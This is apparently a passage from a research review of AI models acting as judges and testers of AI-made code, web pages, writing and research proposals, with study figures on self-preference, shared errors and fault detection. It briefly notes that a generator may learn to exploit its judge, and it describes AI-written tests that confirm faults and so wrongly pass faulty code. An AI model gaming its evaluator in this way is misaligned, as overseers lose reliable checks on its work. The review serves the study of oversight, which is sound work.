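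Kim and colleagues found some evidence of shared errors on a task without a single right answer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same résumé-job pairs themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

That is much higher than most of the figures for fixed claims, but the method inflates it. If the person rating a résumé was unusually harsh, every model's rating will look too generous by the same amount, and the models' errors will seem correlated. Averaging many people's ratings would reduce this effect. A similar study of generated games would need enough human raters per game to separate the models' shared taste from random variation in the human ratings.

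### A preference for one's own work

A judge can also favour its own work, which is a different problem from shared error. It may give that work extra credit even when the work contains no mistakes. Shared error can occur without this bias, because a judge will pass a wrong answer from any author if it would have made the same mistake.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked models' preference for their own text to self-recognition. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from other text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a strong positive correlation between how well a model recognised its own text and how much it favoured that text.

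A judge's preference for its own work may be deserved, though. Suppose a judge gives its own essay 8 out of 10 and a rival's essay 6. The judge is right if people would give the same scores, but it has overrated its own essay by two points if they would give both essays 6. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure, the gap between a judge's scores for itself and for others, can't separate these cases. It proposes subtracting a trusted reference score for the same answer from the judge's score. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), other researchers have used tasks with checkable answers to separate harmful preference from preference for work that really is better.

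*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge ranked its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Because the answer is the same in both rankings, its quality can't explain the difference. However, the outside rankings aren't a ground truth, since those judges could be undervaluing an unusual but correct answer.

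The judges in that test didn't know who had written each answer. When the researchers revealed the names, the preference became slightly weaker. This suggests that the judges preferred a familiar kind of answer and weren't deliberately favoring their own. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the preference.

Not every model favours itself. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that, compared with other judges, models ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%.

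If the judge is a different model from the maker, it can't favour its own work, but it may still favour work similar to its own. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested also favoured similar models from other companies.

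## Do AI judges fare better with AI-made code, websites, writing and research?

AI judges do better when they are given a written description of a correct result than when they have to work out for themselves what would be correct or good. With such a description, they can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. But one strong model did little better than guessing when it judged research proposals.

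### Tests that confirm a fault

A computer can test code in a moment and report a pass or a fail, so code seems the easiest kind of work to check. But every test needs an expected answer, and a model that takes that answer from faulty code may copy the fault into the test.

Suppose a cinema charges 10 for a ticket, but 5 for children under 12 and for people aged 65 or over. A model writes this function:

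```
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 12 or age > 65:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The code should say `age >= 65`. As it stands, a 65-year-old pays 10 instead of 5. Here are three tests that a model might write:

| Test | Faulty function | Corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| Price at age 30 is 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Price at age 65 is 10 | Pass | Fail |
| Price at age 65 is 5 | Fail | Pass |

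The test for age 30 is correct but can't reveal this fault. A model that read the code might write a test that expects a price of 10 at age 65. That test would accept the wrong price, then fail once somebody corrected the function. A model that read the cinema's rules would expect 5 and catch the mistake.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much difference this makes. They asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve short Python tasks from three public collections, ten times each. Every task came with a reference solution and a set of tests. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output, discarded any that failed more than half the tests, and then chose the one that failed the fewest for each task.

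The models wrote new tests for these programs in two ways. In one, the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own answer, as when a user asks a coding assistant for a function and then for tests. In the other, the model started a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written with the faulty program in the conversation detected 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%.

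Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find, so neither shows how many ordinary bugs such tests would catch. The comparison between them is fair, since both kinds of test were tried on the same faults. But every program in the experiment was wrong, and reading correct code can't mislead a model in this way. The experiment therefore measures the harm from reading faulty code, but doesn't show whether models should avoid reading code in general.

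Giving the model the description as well as the code helped it catch only about two percentage points more faults than the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap either. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they still caught fewer faults than the smaller set written from descriptions. On one of the collections, even deliberately vague descriptions alone worked better than the original descriptions with the code.

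### Bugs in real software

These were short exercises, but the same thing happens with real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 faulty methods from open-source Java projects, each with the version that developers later corrected. They showed 11 models either the buggy or the fixed code, asked for tests, and ran every test on both versions:

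| Code the model saw | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that reveal the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The bottom row is only for comparison, because nobody has the fixed code when they are looking for a bug. The models could often write a test that reveals the bug when given the fixed code, but did so much less often when given the buggy code. Most of the other tests passed on both versions of the code or failed on both.

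One bug was in a method that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The method wrongly reported a difference when the program stored the same letters in two different ways. A model that read the buggy method wrote a test that required this wrong answer.

Models that wrote a higher share of revealing tests when given fixed code also tended to write a higher share of confirming tests when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72. This may be because models that follow code closely also follow its mistakes, in which case more capable models won't necessarily have less of this problem.

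The models' tests revealed more bugs when the models couldn't see the faulty method. Given only its name, its inputs and the surrounding code, they wrote tests that revealed the bug in an average of 55 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when they saw the buggy code. The number rose to 73 when a model first described what the method should do and then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code.

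Tests that confirm a fault, by passing only when the code is faulty, can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They added small artificial faults that the projects' own tests missed, then asked a model to write tests for the changed code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the new tests confirmed the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the library, 83% to 91% of the confirming tests still passed only on the faulty code.

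The method pushes the model towards writing tests that treat faults as correct behaviour, because the model gets up to six turns to revise each test until it passes on the given code. Charoosaei and colleagues copied this rule from existing tools, which discard tests that fail. Such a tool cannot reveal a fault in the code it starts from. The rule makes sense for catching future mistakes in code that already works, but not for checking code that a model has just written.

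### Reaching a fault without recognising it

A test can also run the faulty part of a program and still miss the fault. In the cinema example, both tests for age 65 run the faulty code, but only one checks for the right price.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested 6,066 faulty programs written by models, using sets of AI-written tests chosen by three standard methods. On average, the tests made between 32% and 39% of the faulty programs give a different output from the correct program, but they flagged the output as wrong in only 1% to 2% of programs.

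The researchers then took inputs known to expose each fault, hid the code, and asked a model to work out the expected answer from the task description. The models still usually failed to produce a test that caught the fault. The highest detection rate was 28.6%, up from 1%, for GPT-5-mini on one collection of tasks. The rate stayed below 14% in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task collection.

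Those figures come from sets of tests chosen by mutation testing, which favours tests that detect small artificial changes to a program. For tests chosen by how much of the code they run, Hamidi and colleagues report no improvement in any combination. They say they anticipated this because only the tests' expected answers changed. But those answers determine whether a test catches a fault, so it is hard to see why new ones would make no difference.

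These faults were also unusually hard to expose. The models produced 73,785 faulty programs, and the researchers dropped 43,272 of them because at least a quarter of the available tests exposed the fault. Most of the models' faulty programs were therefore easy to expose, though someone would still have to notice that the output was wrong.

Developers often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but coverage can't reveal the problem described here. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written after the code and tests written from the description both ran at least 95% of the lines on average, whichever model wrote them. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared coverage with success at finding real bugs, using more than 100,000 AI-written tests. Coverage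 was a useful guide when the model had seen correct code, but unreliable when the code might already contain the bug.

### Checking against a known answer

Models do better when a person has made the requirement clear. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested five models on ten real Java bugs, each with a manually written description of what the code was supposed to do. The checks that the models wrote agreed more often with the description than with the faulty code. Ten bugs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the advantage that Konstantinou and colleagues found for task descriptions.

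*GUITAR-Bench* (2026) shows that comparing something with a known answer is much easier than finding the answer. It asks AI agents to explore 20 apps containing 95 planted defects and report what is wrong. The agents were unreliable. They often reached the right screen but failed to trigger the defect, or triggered it but didn't recognise the result as faulty.

A separate model judged whether each report described one of the planted defects. In a sample of 60 such decisions, which included near misses, it matched 96.7% of the verdicts that two people settled on after discussing their disagreements. When the two people judged the same cases separately, they agreed on 93.3%. Because these are different comparisons, the higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. But it did this job about as well as people, while the agents did badly at finding the defects in the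 first place.

An AI-written checker can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models wrote to check other agents' work, and looks closely at 16 of them. Eight had passed the tests that the models wrote for them, but those tests used only solutions that the checker already allowed. One checker, for a repair to the web framework Django, limited which files a solution could change, although the task didn't require this. The model's own example of a good solution stayed within that limit, so the test didn't expose the mistake, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't have either.

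Agents may not look for a suitable check unless someone asks. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that in 18 runs, no coding agent chose one on its own. One agent was clearly able to run tests, since it ran a researcher-supplied check 114 times.

### Websites and interactive pages

A program can check some of a web page's requirements, such as whether a button works, but people also care about the page's layout and how it feels to use. Two benchmarks from 2025 give very different impressions of how well AI judges assess web pages.

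*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,825 tasks, including web apps, simulations and small games. A program opens each page a model makes, operates it with a script and takes screenshots before, during and after. An AI judge gets the task, the code, the screenshots and a ten-item checklist written for that task. To test the judge, engineers scored pages that six models had made for 280 tasks. The researchers then took every pair of pages for the same task and counted how often the judge and the engineers ranked them in the same order.

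With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, they agreed on 91% of pairs. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on 654 pairs of pages, and it agreed with experts on only 66%. The best judge in that study, GPT-4.1, agreed with experts on 70%, while people who did the same task agreed with them on 85%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 42%.

Several differences in method could explain the gap. *WebDevJudge* has three possible answers because the experts could call a pair a tie, as they did for 109 of the 654. Ties are hard for people too. When two experts compared pages without a rubric, they agreed on 65% of pairs with ties included and 91% without them. The judge in *WebDevJudge* also saw only the code and opening screen of each page. And if the six models in *ArtifactsBench* differed widely in skill, many of its pairs would have been easy to judge.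 Neither study shows how much each difference matters.

*ArtifactsBench* also compared its ranking of models with one based on people's votes in WebDev Arena, a website where users compare pages made by two models. The two rankings were 94.4% consistent on a measure that adds up the differences in each model's position. This is a strong result, but ranking models is easier than judging individual pages, because a judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. A studio could reasonably use such a judge to choose a model but still not trust its verdict on a particular page.

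The judges in *WebDevJudge* made some mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. When the researchers swapped the order of the two pages, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on roughly one pair in six. The judges also read requirements too literally. One task required a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page labelled the row "Presentation". Under the instructions, equivalent features counted, and a person accepted the row, but the AI judges rejected it.

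### What interaction adds to screenshots

In *ArtifactsBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 79% of pairs when it saw only the code. Adding one screenshot raised agreement to 87%, and adding three raised it to 91%. The extra screenshots probably helped because they showed what changed after a click. With screenshots but no code, agreement was 75%.

An agent that uses the page itself should learn still more, but in *WebDevJudge* it hardly helped. Li and colleagues tested this on 502 specific questions about whether a feature worked. They compared GPT-4.1, which read the code, with UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the page:

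| | Reading the code | Using the page |
|---|---|---|
| Working features accepted | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| Accepted features that did work | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 75.1% | 75.1% |

The model that read the code tended to mark a feature as working because the code for it was there. The agent made this mistake less often, but it rejected nearly a third of the working features, often because it couldn't operate the page properly. Game judges have the same weakness when they can't play well enough to reach the final boss.

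The two made different mistakes, so Li and colleagues combined them, accepting an interactive feature if either accepted it. This raised agreement with the experts from 65.0% to 66.2%, or about eight more pairs out of 654. UI-TARS-1.5 dates from 2025, and newer agents operate software much better, so this gain probably doesn't show how much interaction can add now.

More images don't always help, either. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests whether an agent that uses apps and websites finishes its task and bases its answer on what was on the screen. When the judge looked directly at the screenshots from a session, it agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time. When another step first extracted the relevant evidence from the screenshots, the same judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time, so it had been missing things that were in the images. The extraction step can also introduce errors by recording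 something wrongly.

### Written answers

Most writing can't be tested by running it, so researchers usually compare an AI judge's opinion with the average or majority opinion of several people. This can make the judge look better than it is.

An AI judge can seem to agree with people more than they agree with each other, even when it does no better than one person picked at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer one summary of a piece of code and 40% prefer another. Two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that picks the majority's favourite on 60% of such items has a higher score, but one person picked at random would also match the majority 60% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes this point about judges of software documents, such as the short messages that explain a change to a program. One earlier study compared GPT-4's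 scores for such messages with the average of six people's ratings, but didn't check how well any one person matched the other five.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors to avoid relying on opinion. They had a model slightly damage good answers to difficult questions about software, maths and logic. In one example, instructions for deleting inactive accounts from a database became instructions for deleting every account. Another model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with a user's feedback about the error and once without, and a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions.

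The most informative cases are those in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, because the judge should then prefer it. The judge chose it 81% of the time when a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the revisions, but only 55% of the time when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without feedback were probably subtler, and both of its revisions may have looked equally polished.

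Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether a model is worse at judging errors that it can't fix itself. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72% when it had needed feedback. The gap could mean that a model has the same blind spots as a maker and as a judge, or that some errors are hard for any model to notice. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

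The judge did even worse on answers from real conversations, choosing the corrected revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. But another model had decided which revisions counted as corrected, and people agreed with it much less on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81). So some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices.

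Creative writing is harder still to test in this way. The researchers also planted errors in stories and other creative pieces, but people who checked 32 of them found that 13 weren't errors. Replacing one character with another may spoil a story or just make a different one. The study's main results exclude these pieces, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can tell good fiction from bad. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model's judgments with those of experienced writers or editors, and measure how much the writers and editors disagree among themselves.

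### Research proposals

It may take months of work to find out whether a research idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could at least predict which ideas experts would favour. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals and uses only labels that the researchers said they were strongly confident in.

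Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is clearly below the 77% agreement that Baig and colleagues estimate for another experienced researcher. The model may have been no better than guessing, which would give 50%.

The test may not show models or people at their best. In a comment on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader also thought that Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search. The researchers and the model might have reached different verdicts with more time and a chance to look up earlier work.

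The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred, not which experiments turned out to be useful, so a model could have been right in some cases where it disagreed with the researchers. To check, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results.

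## How can a tester be tested and made more independent?

The usual way to test a tester is to give it artifacts with known faults and count how many it finds. Making it more independent means giving it something the generator lacked or ignored, such as the full requirements, ratings from people or a different way of checking.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing does this for ordinary software. A program makes copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Take the corrected cinema function, which charges 5 if `age < 12 or age >= 65` and 10 otherwise. Suppose it has two tests, which expect a price of 10 at age 30 and 5 at age 65:

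| Change to the code | Effect | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | A 65-year-old pays 10 | Yes |
| `or` becomes `and` | Everyone pays 10 | Yes |
| `<` becomes `<=` | A 12-year-old pays 5 | No |

The tests catch two of the three faults but miss the third, so they need a case at age 12. But mutation testing only alters existing code. If the programmer and the tester both forgot that members get in free, no small change to this function would reveal the omission.

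In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, researchers tested agents on three small grid games, in which they had planted 45 faults by deleting, reordering or adding rules. Agents that only followed the designer's planned routes found fewer faults than agents that also tried things the game shouldn't allow, such as walking through walls. The agents only had to trigger a fault, not recognise it. Fifteen people together found every fault in one game and 90% in the other two, though no one person found them all.

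Newer agents have to notice the fault themselves. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes tests at Riot Games on an unpublished role-playing game. The researchers made two versions of each of 48 quests or groups of quests, one clean and one with a planted fault. One kind of fault made an item appear 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did best, each finding 31 of the 48 planted faults without seeing the game's code.

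GPT-6 Astra also found 11 faults that nobody had planted. A report that matches no planted fault may therefore be correct, and needs checking before it is counted as a false alarm. The AI judge that did this checking, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the code and the answer key, and was also one of the four models under test.

A list of known faults can also come from an earlier tester, in which case it leaves out any faults that tester missed. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 124 faults in 30 games, and the best model found 48%. The list began as 378 reports from an AI tester, and three professional testers then removed the false ones. Later models lose no marks for missing any faults the AI tester overlooked, so the 48% could overstate how many of the games' faults the best model finds.

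### Why planted faults can be too easy

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared natural and planted faults in code that describes computer hardware. Twelve AI reviewers each checked two versions of 42 designs, one with a fault that a language model had made by accident and one with a small planted change. They missed the natural fault in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504.

Ten of the twelve reviewers did better on planted faults than on mistakes made by a model, but they all saw the same 42 designs, so a few hard ones could account for much of the gap. Mahmud suggests that a planted change, such as a swapped operator, stands out because the code around it is correct. When a model makes a mistake, it writes the surrounding code to fit, so the result looks plausible.

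How people plant faults matters too. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates planted bugs in machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. Bugs rated 1 are overt sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, while those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes. *BugGen* (2025) points out that engineers tend to plant faults in the parts of a design they know best, where most of the existing checks are. A tester can then score well without being tried on the neglected parts.

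The answer key may also be wrong. Mahmud found six supposedly faulty designs that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. They made up 5% of the original 120 designs but half the faults that reviewers seemed to miss.

### Including good work

A judge that rejects everything will find every planted fault, so the test also needs good artifacts to detect such a judge. Mahmud's main test used 114 designs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and showed reviewers one version at a time. In total, the twelve reviewers missed 59 faults and rejected correct designs 325 times. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faults but rejected 59% of the correct designs.

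Checking a judge's reasons also helps. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but identified the fault in only 41%. Its other correct verdicts would be little use to an engineer trying to fix the design.

When work has no simple right answer, a researcher can take a good example, spoil a copy and check whether the judge ranks the original higher. For a game, the researcher might swap the left and right keys or remove the sound that confirms a hit. A judge that rates both versions equally has missed a flaw that players would notice.

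The researcher first has to check that the spoiled copy is worse than the original. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model damage answers in four ways: reversing cause and effect, leaving out an essential detail, replacing one name with another, or reversing a logical condition. People confirmed the damage in 59 of 64 technical answers but much less often in creative writing, so a judge that fails to prefer the original of a creative piece may be right.

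Asking a judge to compare two versions can also make it look better than it is. Most of Mahmud's reviewers were better at picking the correct design from a pair than at judging one design alone, but in real use there is no correct version to compare with. Some also favoured whichever design came first. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of 114 pairs when Mahmud swapped the order, so a judge should see each pair in both orders.

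A judge can pass this kind of test and still be poor at choosing between two good games, because the spoiled copy is worse in one known way, while two good games may differ in dozens of ways that matter more to some players than to others.

### Showing the judge what the work had to respect

A judge can't detect some faults unless it knows what the maker was supposed to do. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

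Kumar and colleagues call a judge "blind" if it can't see such material and "informed" if it can. They tested three models both ways on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5.

| | Lowest of three judges | Highest of three judges |
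|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| Claim and document | 0.775 | 0.795 |

The weakest judge with the document easily beat the strongest judge without it, although the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. This is hardly surprising, since a judge needs to read a document to tell whether it supports a claim. The more useful finding is how much harm a judge that hasn't seen the document can do when a system acts on its reports.

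To measure this, Kumar and colleagues used 1,080 answers to instructions with 1,664 specific requirements, such as length or format. A judge reported on each answer, the model that had written it revised it once, and a program counted how many requirements the new version met:

| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
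| Informed judge's report | 88% |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

The models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when they revised using the blind judge's reports. They fixed 98 and broke 56 when they were told only to revise. The blind judge had wrongly reported more than half of the 331 as failures. The rest broke as a side effect of other edits.

This blind judge saw only the answer, but in practice a judge would usually see the user's request too. In a follow-up with 300 answers, the judge saw the request without its specific requirements, as if the developer had given them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points.

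Results on other tasks were less clear. On factual questions, a blind judge's reports lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, but an instruction to revise lowered it almost as much, to 74%. On arithmetic problems, the instruction alone lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, a much larger drop than the blind judge caused. The models often changed solutions that were already right.

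The authors work for a company, Hosho, and based their predictions on a theory of how machines regulate themselves. They recorded 83 predictions in a private file before the experiments, so readers can't verify the date of the predictions. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their own threshold, and most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. But the comparisons above don't depend on the theory, because existing labels or a program determined the scores. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also made the answers worse on all three tasks when it was blind.

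The judge doesn't need to see the whole source. In one test, it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

Showing a judge an example of a good answer may help or hurt. When Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on news summaries, its balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the original article and 0.618 when it also saw a correct human-written summary, because it flagged true sentences that the human summary left out. On questions with one right answer, an example answer helped. Game briefs are more like news articles, since many different games could satisfy the same brief. A judge with one example might mark down a good game for being different, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test games.

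Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison with games. Their best model found 35% of the listed faults when it could only play, and 48% when it also had the design documents and source code. But a model that reads faulty code may treat the fault as intended. Written requirements can't help with qualities that nobody wrote down, and if the requirements are wrong, the generator and the judge may both follow them.

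### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Two judges' answers can sometimes reveal a shared error even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose each judge separately considers two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

Gorbett and colleagues measure the share of such pairs on which both judges accept both claims. They call this share the consistency floor, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower than it.

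To see what the floor misses, let A mean that a judge accepts both claims, and F that it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. These are the only two ways to accept the false claim, so for judges 1 and 2:

false agreement = P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

The first term is the consistency floor. Suppose the judges consider 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and the rate of false agreement is 10%.

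In the other four pairs, at least one judge made an F error. A judge making this error might say that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller. Those answers are as consistent as a correct judge's, so someone who didn't know which number was larger couldn't spot the mistake. If both judges make this error, they look like two accurate judges who agree. Collecting more unlabelled answers won't reveal the error without a further assumption about which claims are true.

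In tests on open-weight models, the raw floor looked impressive partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers. It usually captured less with classifiers that were trained on both claims in each pair, because these rarely contradicted themselves. A low floor may therefore mean only that the judges are consistent.

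The method also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "a player can finish this level" and "no player can finish this level." The pair "this level suits beginners" and "this level suits experts" would not work, because a level could suit both.

### Why more judges don't remove a shared error

Suppose a game deserves a score of 50, and three judges give it 68, 70 and 72. All three overrate it by about 20 points, perhaps because they are impressed by its long description, and they differ by a couple of points for reasons of their own. Judge j's score is:

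sⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

Here q is the game's true quality, c is the error all the judges share, and uⱼ is judge j's individual error. The average score from J judges is q + c + (u₁ + … + u_J)/J. As J grows, the individual errors tend to cancel out, but c remains in full because every score contains it. With a hundred such judges, the average would be very close to 70, which is still 20 points too high.

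The extra judges might even make people more confident in the wrong score. The spread between judges depends only on their individual errors, so it doesn't reveal the 20 points of error they share, which is in line with Afrin and Shihab's proof.

Asking one judge repeatedly has the same problem. Mahmud asked three models for five answers each and used each model's majority verdict. All five answers were the same on 93% to 94% of designs, and voting didn't improve any model's accuracy. Judges that make different mistakes help more, but correcting an error they all share takes outside evidence.

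### Correcting the average with human ratings

A random sample of human ratings can provide that evidence. People rate the sample, and the average difference between their ratings and the judge's is used to correct the judge's average for the whole collection:

corrected average = judge's average on all games + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 1,000 games. People then play 100 of them, chosen at random:

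| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 20 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 10 |

In this sample, the judge passes 88 games and people pass 70, so the judge's pass rate is 18 points too high. Subtracting 18 points from the judge's 90% pass rate for all 1,000 games gives a corrected rate of 72%. This works even if the judge's errors are large and other judges share them, as long as the sample is random and people's verdicts are right.

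The correction still depends on which games people happened to play, which gives it a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of about 4.6 points, so this judge adds very little precision.

A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. If there are many more games than human ratings, and r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, the best weighting reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction r². In the example, r is about 0.43, so the reduction is about 18%. Halving the number would require a correlation of about 0.71.

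Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge no more accurate than the generator can't save much human rating. Suppose the generator gets 900 of 1,000 games right, and the judge's verdict is also right on 900. The judge is most useful here if it catches all 100 bad games and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Then r² is 0.44, so even in this best case people have to rate 56% as many games as they would without the judge. If the generator and judge both improve but remain equally accurate, the saving gets closer to half but never reaches it.

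The correction applies to the average, so it can't show which of the judge's individual verdicts are wrong. It also has to be repeated when the generator changes, because a generator that learns to exploit the judge will produce new kinds of error that an old sample won't include.

People make mistakes too, and as with the résumé ratings, one person's harshness can look like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that a second source of ratings solves this problem if its errors are unrelated to those of the first source and the judges. Researchers measure the judges' errors against each source separately, then calculate how the two sets of errors vary together, which removes the effect of each source's noise.

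### Using a different kind of checker

A program that calculates an answer is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a model that can be convinced by an explanation, because how polished the work looks doesn't affect the calculation. For example, a solver can search a level for a route to the exit, and a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical argument.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents such a checker for claims in research papers. Someone first translates a claim, such as "one method beats another on four named datasets", into a formal language, and a program then compares the relevant numbers. In a test with 553 faults planted in papers' tables, the program caught them all and raised no false alarms on 19 sound examples. A language-model judge with the same evidence caught 342, and one that also had a calculator caught 319.

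These results cover only claims that the program could check. Of 243 claims from existing papers, He and colleagues could accurately express just 54 in the formal language and link them to evidence. The program reached a verdict on 40 of these and reported that eight contradicted their evidence. Two of the eight were errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed. In four others, the program checked correctly, but the machine-readable version of the paper contained a mistake.

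The formal statement can also be wrong. One paper claims that a certain measure predicts a model's accuracy better than the usual one on four datasets, and explicitly excludes a fifth where the usual measure does better. A program that checked all five would wrongly report the claim as false, even if its calculations were correct.

The same thing can happen with the two-floor level. Suppose the person writing its rules forgets that players can't climb back up from the landing, and both the generator and the solver use those rules. The generator could build a level that requires climbing back up, and the solver would wrongly report that players can finish it. To reduce this risk, a second person could write the solver's rules from the finished game without seeing the generator's version. They could also test the solver on a few levels already known to be impossible.

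Some checkers fall between a solver and a language-model judge. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small model that estimates only whether one statement follows from another, and combined the model's results in a graph of claims and evidence. On answers based on retrieved text, the checker found 92.7% of the marked errors and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than an informed language-model judge, which found 91.5%. But it treated paraphrases as unsupported, and on one set of summaries it flagged 92% of the correct ones.
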